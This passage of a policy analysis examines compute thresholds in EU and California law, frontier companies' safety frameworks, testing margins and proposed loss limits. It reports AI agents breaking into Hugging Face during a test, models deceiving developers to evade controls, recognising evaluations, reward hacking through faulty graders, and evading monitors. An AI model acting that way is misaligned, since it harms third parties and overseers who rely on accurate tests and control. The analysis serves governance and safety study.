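Compute spent on a larger inference budget doesn't count either. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 10^11 parameters uses roughly 10^19 FLOP to write 50 million tokens. Scores on AISI's cyber tests were still rising at that budget. A million such runs by users would take as much compute as the EU threshold, 10^25 FLOP, but add nothing to the model's counted total.

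The computation used to run a model counts toward the training total when it is part of training. Suppose a model writes 50 attempts at an exploit. The computation counts if the developer uses the attempts for reinforcement learning, but not if an attacker generates them with the finished model and keeps the one that works.

### Modifying another company's model

Many companies start from a model that someone else trained. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, such a company becomes a provider with duties of its own if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

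Some rule of this kind is necessary, because if everyone who fine-tuned a model became a provider, hobbyists would have to write technical documentation for the Commission. Zhang and colleagues found scores for about 7,000 versions of language models, many of them small adaptations of the same few base models.

But a third is a lot of compute, and the one-third test gives odd results near the 10^25 threshold. For the model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a third is 3 × 10^24. If another company did the post-training that took 1.8 × 10^24, it would not become a provider under this test, even though the model's total compute would exceed 10^25. The original developer would have to notify the Commission if it did the same training.

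The rule fits ordinary fine-tuning, which in 2024 typically took about 1% of pretraining compute, but it fits reasoning training badly. Epoch AI, in an essay with writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, estimates that OpenAI probably turned GPT-4o into o1 with less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on MATH Level 5. DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero used about a fifth of the base model's compute and raised its score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. Another company could have made either improvement without becoming a provider. Cursor's Composer 1.5 would easily exceed the rule's threshold, because its post-training took more compute than its base model's pretraining.

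A modifier can add up to a third of the original model's training compute without becoming a provider, so larger models can be modified more before the rule applies. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the limit is about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the threshold above which a new model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Under the guidelines, the one-third rule is an indicative criterion, so the Commission has some room to depart from it.

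California's law also seems to leave out most modifiers. The Department of Technology's text defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. On a plain reading, a company that adds a modest amount of training to someone else's 10^26-operation model does not fit that definition.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some at the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. He added that Anthropic had been proposing a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June.

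Outsiders would have had trouble working this out. An estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* puts Claude Mythos at about 10^27 FLOP. It starts from 300 megawatts of chips, which can perform about 4 × 10^20 low-precision operations a second. Running for three months at 40% of that speed gives

4 × 10^20 × 0.4 × 7.9 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^27

The estimate and the disclosure can both be right, since Mythos may be one of the few models above 10^26. But the calculation gives how much compute a company could have used for a run, rather than how much it did use. It would have overestimated the compute for most of the year's other Claude models by a factor of more than ten.

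This weakens one of the main arguments for compute thresholds, which is that outsiders can check them. Heim and Koessler suggested that a cloud provider could verify a developer's figure. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer rents, but it may find it much harder to tell how many chip-hours went into a particular model, because the customer also uses the chips for experiments and serving users.

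Anthropic presumably still counts as a frontier developer under California's SB 53, because training one model with more than 10^26 operations is enough. But the law's transparency report and incident rules apply only to frontier models, so they don't cover a Claude model below that threshold, however capable it is. The EU's threshold would cover any such model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

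### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed. In August the company asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

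According to a California review that McCandlish cited, relying on the 10^26 threshold left incidents like this one out of scope. The review is apparently *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a state report that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November.

Compute is probably not the whole explanation, because OpenAI might have had no duty to report the break-in even with a threshold of 10^25. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mostly by its consequences, such as death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in injured nobody, and it began during a test, though not one designed to provoke deception.

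California's officials seem to want to fix both problems. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), which announces the report, recommends broader incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies. On 7 December, state assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill to carry out many of the recommendations. It would lower the threshold to 10^25 and strengthen enforcement, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The attorney general is co-sponsoring the bill, which has not yet become law.

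SB 53 already has a slower way to update its definitions. The Department of Technology must review them every year and advise the legislature, which then has to pass any change. The department's first deadline is 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

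Orrick says the annual review responded to a fear that the law would gradually cover too many developers as computing got cheaper and more models crossed 10^26. Instead, some of the strongest models fell below the threshold. Lawmakers partly foresaw this. The text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. But nobody seems to have planned for a large company's frontier models falling below the threshold.

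### Distillation

More efficient training probably explains much of Anthropic's result, since its models' loss fell a good deal while most stayed under 10^26 FLOP. Distillation is another way to get a strong model from a small training run.

In distillation, a student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token, whereas in ordinary pretraining a model learns only from the token that came next. If the teacher is choosing a variable name in a program, it might give 60% to one name, 25% to another and almost nothing to the rest. The student gets much more information from these probabilities than from the single name that appears in the file, so it learns faster.

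DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters. Epoch AI reports that training it took 3% of the teacher's compute. Companies now use distillation at a much larger scale because small models are cheaper and faster to run. Meta, for instance, distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

Suppose a student with 10^11 parameters trains on 10^13 tokens. Its training takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold. But if the teacher uses 10^12 parameters on each token, computing its probabilities for all the text takes another 2 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If this counts, the student's total is 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. The recital counts synthetic data generation, but a teacher that only supplies probabilities generates no text, so a developer could argue either way. Epoch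 AI notes that current policies typically count only the student's run, which also leaves out the teacher's training.

This gap matters less when one company trains both models, because the regulator will usually know about the teacher already, and tests of the teacher give a reasonable idea of what the student can do. It is more serious when a second company trains a student on answers collected from the teacher's public service. The first company has legal duties for the teacher, while the second may have none for a model that can do many of the same things. New York's original clause on distilled models addressed this case directly, but it also covered models that cost only $5 million.

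### Other compute that the totals leave out

Developers also spend compute on preparing training data. Microsoft trained phi-4 on a lot of text written by GPT-4o, and generating that text took about 25% as much compute as pretraining phi-4. Epoch AI considers phi-4 an extreme case, but for a model pretrained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the same proportion would add 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP and put it over the EU threshold. The 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, would not have counted the compute used to generate the data.

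Synthetic data has also become harder to define. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, used models to generate complete training environments, with tools, tasks and grading rules. Models can also filter existing text or add worked steps to it. It isn't obvious how much of the compute used for this should count toward the training total.

Existing metrics also ignore all the compute used for reward models, according to Epoch AI. These models score attempts during reinforcement learning when no simple program can check them, and training one may require millions of sample answers. OpenAI's researchers partly credited a verifier of this sort for their 2025 gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

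Adding all these items to the total would not make it a good measure of capability, because some compute improves a model far more than other compute. Epoch AI thinks performance would barely have changed if OpenAI had used o1's reasoning compute to continue pretraining GPT-4o. When the EU drafted its Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, so a plain sum did little harm, but it becomes less meaningful as the share of reasoning training grows. Epoch AI argues that regulators could simply update the compute threshold from time to time if pretraining efficiency were the only change. New training methods are harder to correct for, because nobody knows how much each contributes or how they interact.

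Even with better accounting, the total leaves out inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model trained with just over 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with just over 10^26 if users paid for roughly 25 times as much inference compute per answer.

### Which objections apply to a filter

Epoch AI accepts much of Heim and Koessler's case for using compute as a first filter to select models for capability tests. It adds that regulators can compare compute across companies, and expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing first in the models that use the most compute.

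Many of the objections matter little when a compute threshold is used as a filter to decide which models to test. Two models trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP may differ greatly in ability, but the EU's threshold covers both, and testers can then tell them apart. The developer of a large, harmless model has to do some paperwork. Testers can also include scaffolds and long inference runs when they test a model above the threshold.

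A dangerous model below the threshold is the serious problem, because nobody has to test it. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made a similar argument in 2024, calling compute thresholds short-sighted. Hooker expected them to fail because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and small models often outperformed much larger older ones. This objection applies even if the threshold is only a filter for deciding which models to test, since a filter works only if models below it can't be made dangerous.

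The best evidence on this is the ceiling that Zhang and colleagues fitted to scores after post-training. It supports using a compute threshold as a filter, because a filter needs only a ceiling, not a prediction for each model. A fixed threshold could have worked for the abilities whose ceiling stayed fairly steady, but not for mathematics, where the ceiling rose steeply. If the ceiling for exploit writing has also risen steeply, a threshold that was safely low in 2023 may be too high now.

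The defence of compute as a filter also assumes that models above the threshold then get a closer look. The EU requires testing for those models, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. SB 53 neither requires such testing nor allows such designation. Developers of models above 10^26 operations must make disclosures, and models below that level fall outside the rules on frontier models. Compute alone determines whether California treats a model as a frontier model, and revenue then determines how much its developer must publish. The objections to compute as a sole test therefore apply almost fully to SB 53, although Heim and Koessler never recommended using compute that way.

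*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the expert report that shaped SB 53, had warned about this in 2025. According to *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, the report argues that static thresholds are both too narrow and too broad. They can miss a small model that helps design malware and cover a large one that only analyses business data. But LawAI, a legal research group that commented on the draft, agreed with the report that compute thresholds, combined with other measures, were preferable for the time being to thresholds based on the developer. LawAI mainly called for regular updating, warning that without it a law might soon, by default, stop covering the systems that lawmakers had in mind.

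### Sparing small developers

Compute thresholds also appeal to people who worry less about missed models than about the burden on small companies. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* takes this view of SB 53. It also warns against states adopting different definitions. A Michigan bill, for example, has no compute threshold and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

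Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 would weaken this advantage. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of that size costs about $7 million, which many start-ups can raise. Anthropic's proposal avoids this problem by applying the lower threshold only to large developers, but it could miss a small company that releases the weights of a dangerous model. SB 53 at least requires a transparency report from small developers whose models exceed 10^26.

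### Setting the threshold lower

Regulators could account for post-training gains by setting compute thresholds lower. If good post-training improves a model as much as ten times the training compute would, as Epoch estimated for early reasoning models, and models become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP without it, the threshold should be 10^25. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted an international agreement with much stricter limits. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23. The separate post-training limit would cover a large reinforcement learning run even on an old base model.

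The same draft would place any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips under monitoring. This answers the objection about inference more directly. A training total doesn't measure what users do with a finished model, but large-scale inference needs chips just as training does, and inspectors can find a building full of them. Such monitoring would be far more intrusive than anything in the EU's or California's laws, and it would do little to stop a criminal who rents enough computing power for a single exploit.

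Lowering the threshold provides only a temporary margin if training keeps getting more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, which is Ho and colleagues' very uncertain estimate, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about 15 months of efficiency gains. If AB 1 passed in 2027, models as capable as those it would have covered when it was introduced might take less than 10^25 FLOP to train by early 2028.

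The legislature could keep lowering the threshold to match. After three years at the same rate, it would fall from 10^25 to about 4.6 × 10^22. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of that size costs around $32,000, which a university lab, a small start-up or a determined hobbyist could afford.

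## Safety margins and repeat testing in company policies

An AI company can rewrite its safety policy in weeks, while a legislature can take years to change a compute threshold. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. In these policies, companies name danger levels, such as the ability to help someone with basic training make a biological weapon, and promise safeguards for models that reach them. To keep that promise, they have to notice when a model reaches one of these levels, even though post-training and new scaffolds keep improving models between tests.

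Staff usually test a model on a particular date and choose a trigger for the next test, such as a number of months or a rise in compute. They leave a margin below the danger level to allow for improvement between tests. For example, if the bug-finding model would be dangerous at a success rate of 60% and might gain ten points before the next test, staff should act once it scores 50%.

### How large the margin must be

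Suppose enhancements improve a model each year as much as multiplying its training compute by g would, and the company tests every m months. The margin M must then be at least

M = g^(m/12)

M is a compute-equivalent gain. With tests every six months, M is 2 (4^0.5) if g is 4 and about 3.2 (10^0.5) if g is 10. A model should pass only if it would still be below the danger level with M times as much training compute.

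| Time between tests | Margin if g = 4 | Margin if g = 10 | Margin if g = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 6 months | 2 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 12 months | 4 | 10 | 40 |

These values of g span the range in Lifland, Becker and Campos's forecast, which had tenfold a year as its rough central estimate.

To use the margin, staff have to convert it into test points. On a dangerous-capability test with the same slope as GPQA Diamond, about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a twofold margin would be 3.6 points and a 3.2-fold margin would be 6 points. But if a model succeeds on about half of 100 tasks, its score has a standard error of five points from chance alone. Staff could run the test correctly and still not know whether the model was inside the margin. Adding tasks would reduce the error but make the test slower.

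The formula also starts from the model's true ability on the day of the test, so the elicitation gap needs a separate allowance. And it assumes safeguards are ready as soon as the next test is due. If finishing that test and installing safeguards take another two months, the margin has to cover eight months, and at g = 10 it rises from 3.2 to 4.6.

This kind of allowance fails when a new method arrives suddenly, because the formula spreads improvement evenly over the year. Epoch AI's central estimate is that reasoning training was equivalent to about 10 times the compute. If a company adopted a similar method a week after a test, the improvement would immediately exceed a margin of 3.2. Averaging past jumps into g helps little. One tenfold jump every four years multiplies g by only 1.8, which raises the six-month margin from 2 to 2.7 if g was 4.

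More frequent tests don't solve this on their own. With monthly tests and g = 10, the formula gives a margin of just 1.2, but the jump is still tenfold. A company would do better to test again whenever it changes its training method, before many people use the new version.

### Why Anthropic gave up its multiples

Early policies based their triggers on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a model with three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, which is a ninefold effective scale-up. Such a trigger can cover a more capable model that needed no extra FLOP, which the legal thresholds in California and the EU can't.

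Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic had to test a model again after a fourfold rise in effective compute or three months of accumulated post-training improvements. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, a fourfold rise would take between seven and eight months, so the three-month limit would usually have come first. Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a model that passed the tests and one that would be dangerous.

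The sixfold buffer roughly suited that schedule. In the worst case, a model would be just short of both triggers, with nearly four times the effective compute and nearly three months of enhancements. The combined gain would be about 5.7 (4 × 1.4) at g = 4, just inside the buffer, and about 7.1 at g = 10, outside it. These figures are too high if effective compute already includes some of the post-training gains.

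In October 2024 Anthropic extended the three months to six. The same calculation then gives a buffer of 8 at g = 4 and 12.6 at g = 10, so the buffer should have grown, but Anthropic dropped it and promised to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect its models. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let it deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the danger levels.

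Anthropic's main reason was that the three-month schedule had pushed teams to keep running evaluations when they could have been making them more thorough. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted finishing one round three days late because staff were still improving their elicitation. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several answers. The company's methods could not predict a buffer with confidence, and in one domain staff had not designed the tests to establish one.

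A thorough test twice a year may well be safer than a poor one every quarter, provided that the company widens its safety margin to match. At g = 10, testing every six months instead of every three requires a margin 1.8 times as large. A rushed test can easily underestimate capabilities by more than that, as AISI's sevenfold jump in time horizon with a larger token cap suggests.

The argument for dropping the number is weaker, because a company that can't say how large its margin is still has reason to choose a cautious figure and publish the uncertainty. Anthropic considered the risk minimal in 2024 because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, and it accepted that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

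### What the policies required in late 2026

Anthropic has also dropped the fourfold trigger. It rewrote its policy in February 2026, and on 2 December it still listed version 3.4, from July, as the latest. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and some internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, but the policy doesn't define "significantly" with a number. Each report must include evaluation results for every model it covers, but the policy doesn't require staff to rerun old tests with new techniques.

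This gap may matter little for Anthropic's newest models. The company released three versions of Claude Fable between June and the autumn, and each release gave it a reason to test well before six months had passed. The gap matters more for older models that remain on sale, since users can keep giving them better scaffolds.

Google DeepMind's first framework, which *The Frontier Safety Framework* dates to May 2024, also used a compute multiple similar to Anthropic's. Under Google's April 2026 *Frontier Safety Framework*, staff choose alert thresholds that should flag a model if it may reach a danger level before its next full assessment. They may test more often or move the thresholds if progress is too fast for the existing buffer, but Google gives no figure for that buffer.

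Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it. After a post-training run, staff check various versions for a material change in capability, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size and origin. They may add shortened dangerous-capability tests. A later version gets another full assessment before release only if the change could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk.

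This is a sensible way to limit cost, and because the check follows the training run, it can catch the effects of a new method without waiting for a scheduled date. But general benchmarks can miss a narrow skill. If reinforcement learning on security problems made a model much better at writing exploits, its general scores might hardly change. Google may also raise an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if staff judge that the model is still far from the danger level. That is reasonable when the first threshold was too cautious, but it also lets a company reduce its safety margin just when a model has used it up.

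Under its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI does not deploy a model at the "High" level of danger until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI gave no details of its capability tests and had not yet specified its responses at the Critical level.

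OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules again in August 2026, when models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The training run itself would trigger this requirement. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put the proposal into practice.

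Meta bases its policy on outcomes. It lists catastrophes it must prevent and promises to stop development if its safeguards fail, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). But this applies only to models that would "uniquely enable" such a catastrophe, so a model that became dangerous through a new scaffold might not qualify if rival models could already do the same thing. Meta also runs threat-modelling exercises periodically but doesn't say how often.

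### How the frameworks scored on post-training

In a December 2025 assessment for SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, many adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Three of the criteria directly concern repeat testing.

| Does the company explain... | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
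|---|---|---|
| why its elicitation is thorough enough? | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five companies at 0% |
| how often it tests? | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | Seven companies at 10% or below |
| how post-training enhancements affect its assessments? | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Seven companies at 10% or below |

Anthropic got half marks on the post-training criterion because it took widely accessible enhancements into account when judging a model's capabilities. Microsoft got the same score for promising to re-evaluate models at least every six months to see how far fine-tuning and tools had advanced. The seven lowest scorers did not address how fine-tuning, scaffolding or similar methods could make a model more capable.

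Neither of the top scorers earned its marks for a safety margin. Accounting for current enhancements helps close the elicitation gap at the time of the test, and retesting every six months limits how long a company can remain unaware of new enhancements. A company could do both and still pass a model that one good scaffold would bring to the danger level.

Anthropic got full marks for test frequency as the only company with both a time limit and a compute trigger. Naver, a South Korean internet company, tests every three months or when performance rises sixfold. Anthropic rewrote its policy two months after the assessment and removed the compute trigger, so it would probably score lower now. Stelling and colleagues also warn that the scores involve judgement and that written commitments may not match practice. A company that tests carefully but publishes little would score badly.

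### Models inside the company

A rule that ties testing to release doesn't cover the months when only a developer's own staff and systems use a model. Reinforcement learning may be changing the weights throughout that time, so test results for one version may not apply to the version in use a few days later.

In 2026, OpenAI encountered dangerous capabilities before release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was not using its monitoring on the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face because, by Pachocki's account, it had underestimated what the model could do. In early August, after only a few days of internal tests, OpenAI warned that Astra might have reached the Critical level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that rating on 1 September,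 making Astra the first OpenAI model to reach it.

OpenAI responded with continuous monitoring. Constantin reports that classifiers now check the model's internal activity at every token, with a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds about 20% to compute costs. OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and paused about two weeks of such training for models it was preparing to deploy.

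A monitor detects what a model does, so a model that never tries to break out during training will set off no alarm, however good it would be at breaking out. A capability test measures what the model could do if someone asked. Monitoring can limit the damage when a safety margin turns out to be too small, but it can't show how much margin is left.

In its current policy, Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed. Anthropic may make that determination some time after the model becomes dangerous. The rule covers only risks from misaligned models and automated research, so skill at cyberattacks alone would not trigger it.

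Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review process for models before internal deployment. It lists the possibility that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its analysis of misaligned models. The company was less worried about this in 2024, when it dropped the sixfold buffer.

Google checks for changes after post-training runs, but for misuse risks such as cyberattack it requires safeguards on a model's use only before external release. For models that could speed up AI research, it also requires them before high-risk internal use. This difference makes sense if the main worry is criminals, who can't reach an internal model unless they steal it, but the Hugging Face break-in involved no criminal.

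### Models with published weights

Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw them, so the next test comes too late to help. The margin then has to cover the whole period in which the model could still do harm. If that period is T years,

M = g^T

Over two years, M is 16 at g = 4 and 100 at g = 10. For a hosted model that the company tests every six months, M is 2 at g = 4 and 3.2 at g = 10.

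The larger figures are probably too high. Enhancements overlap, and a single base model can improve only so far, so g should fall as people use up the easy gains. But nobody has measured how quickly it falls for dangerous capabilities, and a company that publishes weights can't correct an estimate that turns out too low.

Google allows weaker security for a model that has reached a danger level if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The rule includes no separate margin for later improvements. Few companies plan to track the conditions that would affect such a margin. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 company frameworks on whether they provided for monitoring outside changes, such as the falling cost of elicitation, and 10 scored 10% or below. Meta, which has published the weights of its Llama models, scored 25% for acknowledging that money may become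 less of a barrier to misuse.

A hundredfold margin would stop companies from publishing the weights of almost any model near the frontier. Some would object that this achieves little if an equally capable open model is already available, but small steps beyond the last open model can add up. To rely less on guesswork, a developer could first host a model for a year, retest it with each new technique, and publish the weights only if the measured gains were small enough.

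## Other triggers: capability tests, loss limits and rules for companies and systems

Companies can rewrite their safety policies at will, and compute thresholds now miss some of the strongest models. Lawmakers could instead base legal duties on a model's test results, its pretraining loss, how a company divides its computing power, the company's size, or what people build with the model after release. The triggers that apply earliest are the least informative about what a model can do, while capability tests are the most informative but require a finished or nearly finished model.

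### Capability tests as the legal trigger

Under a capability trigger, legal duties would apply to any model that reaches a set score on a dangerous-capability test, for example by building a working exploit in half of its attempts. The rule would cover such models whatever their training compute, including both a small distilled model and a frontier Claude model below 10^26 FLOP. The EU already has a partial version, since the Commission can designate a model below the EU's compute threshold because of its benchmark results.

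The developer, a hired evaluator or a government body such as AISI could run the test. A developer's legal duties grow with its model's score, so a developer that runs its own test has little reason to look hard for dangerous capabilities. Without cheating, it could make the model look weaker than it is by skipping the fine-tuning, using a plain scaffold and stopping early.

A law would therefore have to specify the test set-up as well as the score. In AISI's cyber tests, a larger token cap alone raised the best models' time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. If a statute set the trigger at eight hours without specifying a token cap, a developer could put the same model above or below the trigger by changing the cap. A statute that did specify a cap would go out of date, because newer models gain more from long runs.

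Developers could also use chance to avoid the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a score of 50% on 100 tasks. A model with a true success rate of 55% has about a 13% chance of scoring below that. A developer who ran the test five times with fresh tasks and reported only the lowest score would avoid the trigger about half the time, so the law would have to require developers to report every result.

Tests also become less useful as models improve, which is one of Pachocki's main complaints about them. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news report, summarises the argument that models quickly reach the top of any benchmark for a specific task. Zero Energy, for example, was beaten the first time AISI used it. A regulator with the power to replace tests could keep up better than a legislature, but developers would have less warning of what would put them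 over the threshold. Pachocki also expects models to get better at recognising evaluations. A model that behaves differently in a test could score too low even if its developer did everything right.

The hardest problem with capability tests as a trigger is that a model must exist before anyone can test it. By then its developer has stored weights that someone could steal, and may have let staff and automated agents use the model. In the Hugging Face case, the break-in happened during a capability test, so a duty triggered by the test result would have started too late.

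A law could require tests of checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. But a checkpoint from pretraining may fail at tasks that the same model will manage after reinforcement learning, as happened on BoxNet. The developer would have to give each checkpoint some post-training before the test, which is expensive and still might not match the final recipe. A capability trigger catches a post-training jump if someone repeats the test afterwards. The law then needs another rule for when to repeat the test, which companies have struggled to set in their own policies.

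### Pachocki's proposal for loss limits

When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures in November 2026, he also proposed that AI companies use loss to decide when to stop. Under his proposal, whose central passage Davidmanheim quotes, companies would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and promise not to cross each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

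A common loss limit would be stricter than the thresholds in existing law, because a developer that crossed it would be breaking a promise to stop. Crossing the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP only adds extra duties. A legislature could still use a loss figure to trigger duties of that kind.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. At 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, a model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI's unreleased November model was already at 0.732. At the 2026 pace that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimated, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the pace of 2022 to 2025, reaching 0.70 would take about a year and a half.

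OpenAI's experience in mathematics made the proposal urgent. According to KIberblick, solutions to long-open problems began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread soon after the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki thinks AI research could advance as suddenly and doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep up.

A loss limit has advantages over a compute threshold. Better algorithms and cleaner data lower the loss, so the limit could cover the Claude models that reached the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP. Thezvi quotes Tenobrus, a METR employee, who for this reason considers loss a much better basis than compute alone, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

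Loss also gives earlier warning than a capability test. A developer can measure it throughout pretraining and can often predict its final value from small runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. A company that had agreed to stop at a loss of 0.70 could halt the run at that point, before any reinforcement learning.

### The weaknesses that Pachocki named

Pachocki himself listed four weaknesses, including that companies measure loss on their own data, so their figures aren't comparable. Differences between tokenizers make this worse. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token and would make them look closer to any fixed limit.

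Dividing a file's total loss by its bytes instead of its tokens removes this difference, and OpenAI staff replied that this adjustment would not be hard. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. Ivanov did something similar for open-weight models, using text from after all their training cut-offs. The results were much the same on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix. This partly eases Ord's worry that a test on code makes recent models look too good because developers have trained them more heavily on code.

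Loss also doesn't directly measure ability at any particular task. Nobody can convert a loss of 0.70 into a success rate at writing exploits, and thezvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. So any particular limit is a guess about where the danger begins. Larsen and colleagues aren't very worried about this because they think companies should slow down now anyway, but a regulator who had to defend the number in court would probably care more.

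Pachocki's other two weaknesses concern post-training and the floor, which is the lowest loss a model could reach. Long reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering the loss of its base model. Nobody knows where the floor is. If it were 0.60, a fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.68, the same fall would remove 75% and might bring a much larger change in ability.

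### Kaplan's reply

In December, Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes them.

The first problem with loss limits is that they miss capability gains from post-training. Kaplan notes that a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the stronger o3. For example, a rule that blocked models with a loss below 0.90 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5, at 0.876, but allowed o3, at 0.902.

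Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. A cap that covered only pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are automatically graded tasks, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. For instance, if a faulty grader counted any crash as a success, the bug-finding model might learn to damage the image program's installation instead of finding a flaw in its code.

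According to 凤凰网, Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: the overall ability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would cover much of what loss misses after pretraining. Measuring evasion would be especially useful, since Pachocki wants companies to wait until they can monitor their models better. But all three require a model that someone can run, so they would trigger about as late as other capability tests. The research speed-up is also hard to measure. Even with unusual access to Anthropic, METR could give only a wide range for the company's overall acceleration.

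### Raising the loss on purpose

Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of gaming. A model that never outputs the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to some tokens in the test text.

An auditor would notice that trick at once, but a developer could do something milder. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.69, and a token that makes up 1% of the test text normally gets a probability of 0.5. If the developer trains the model to give that token a probability of 0.001, the loss rises by

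0.01 × ln(0.5 / 0.001) ≈ 0.06

The model now has a loss of 0.75 and appears to be well short of the window. A little fine-tuning would undo the change.

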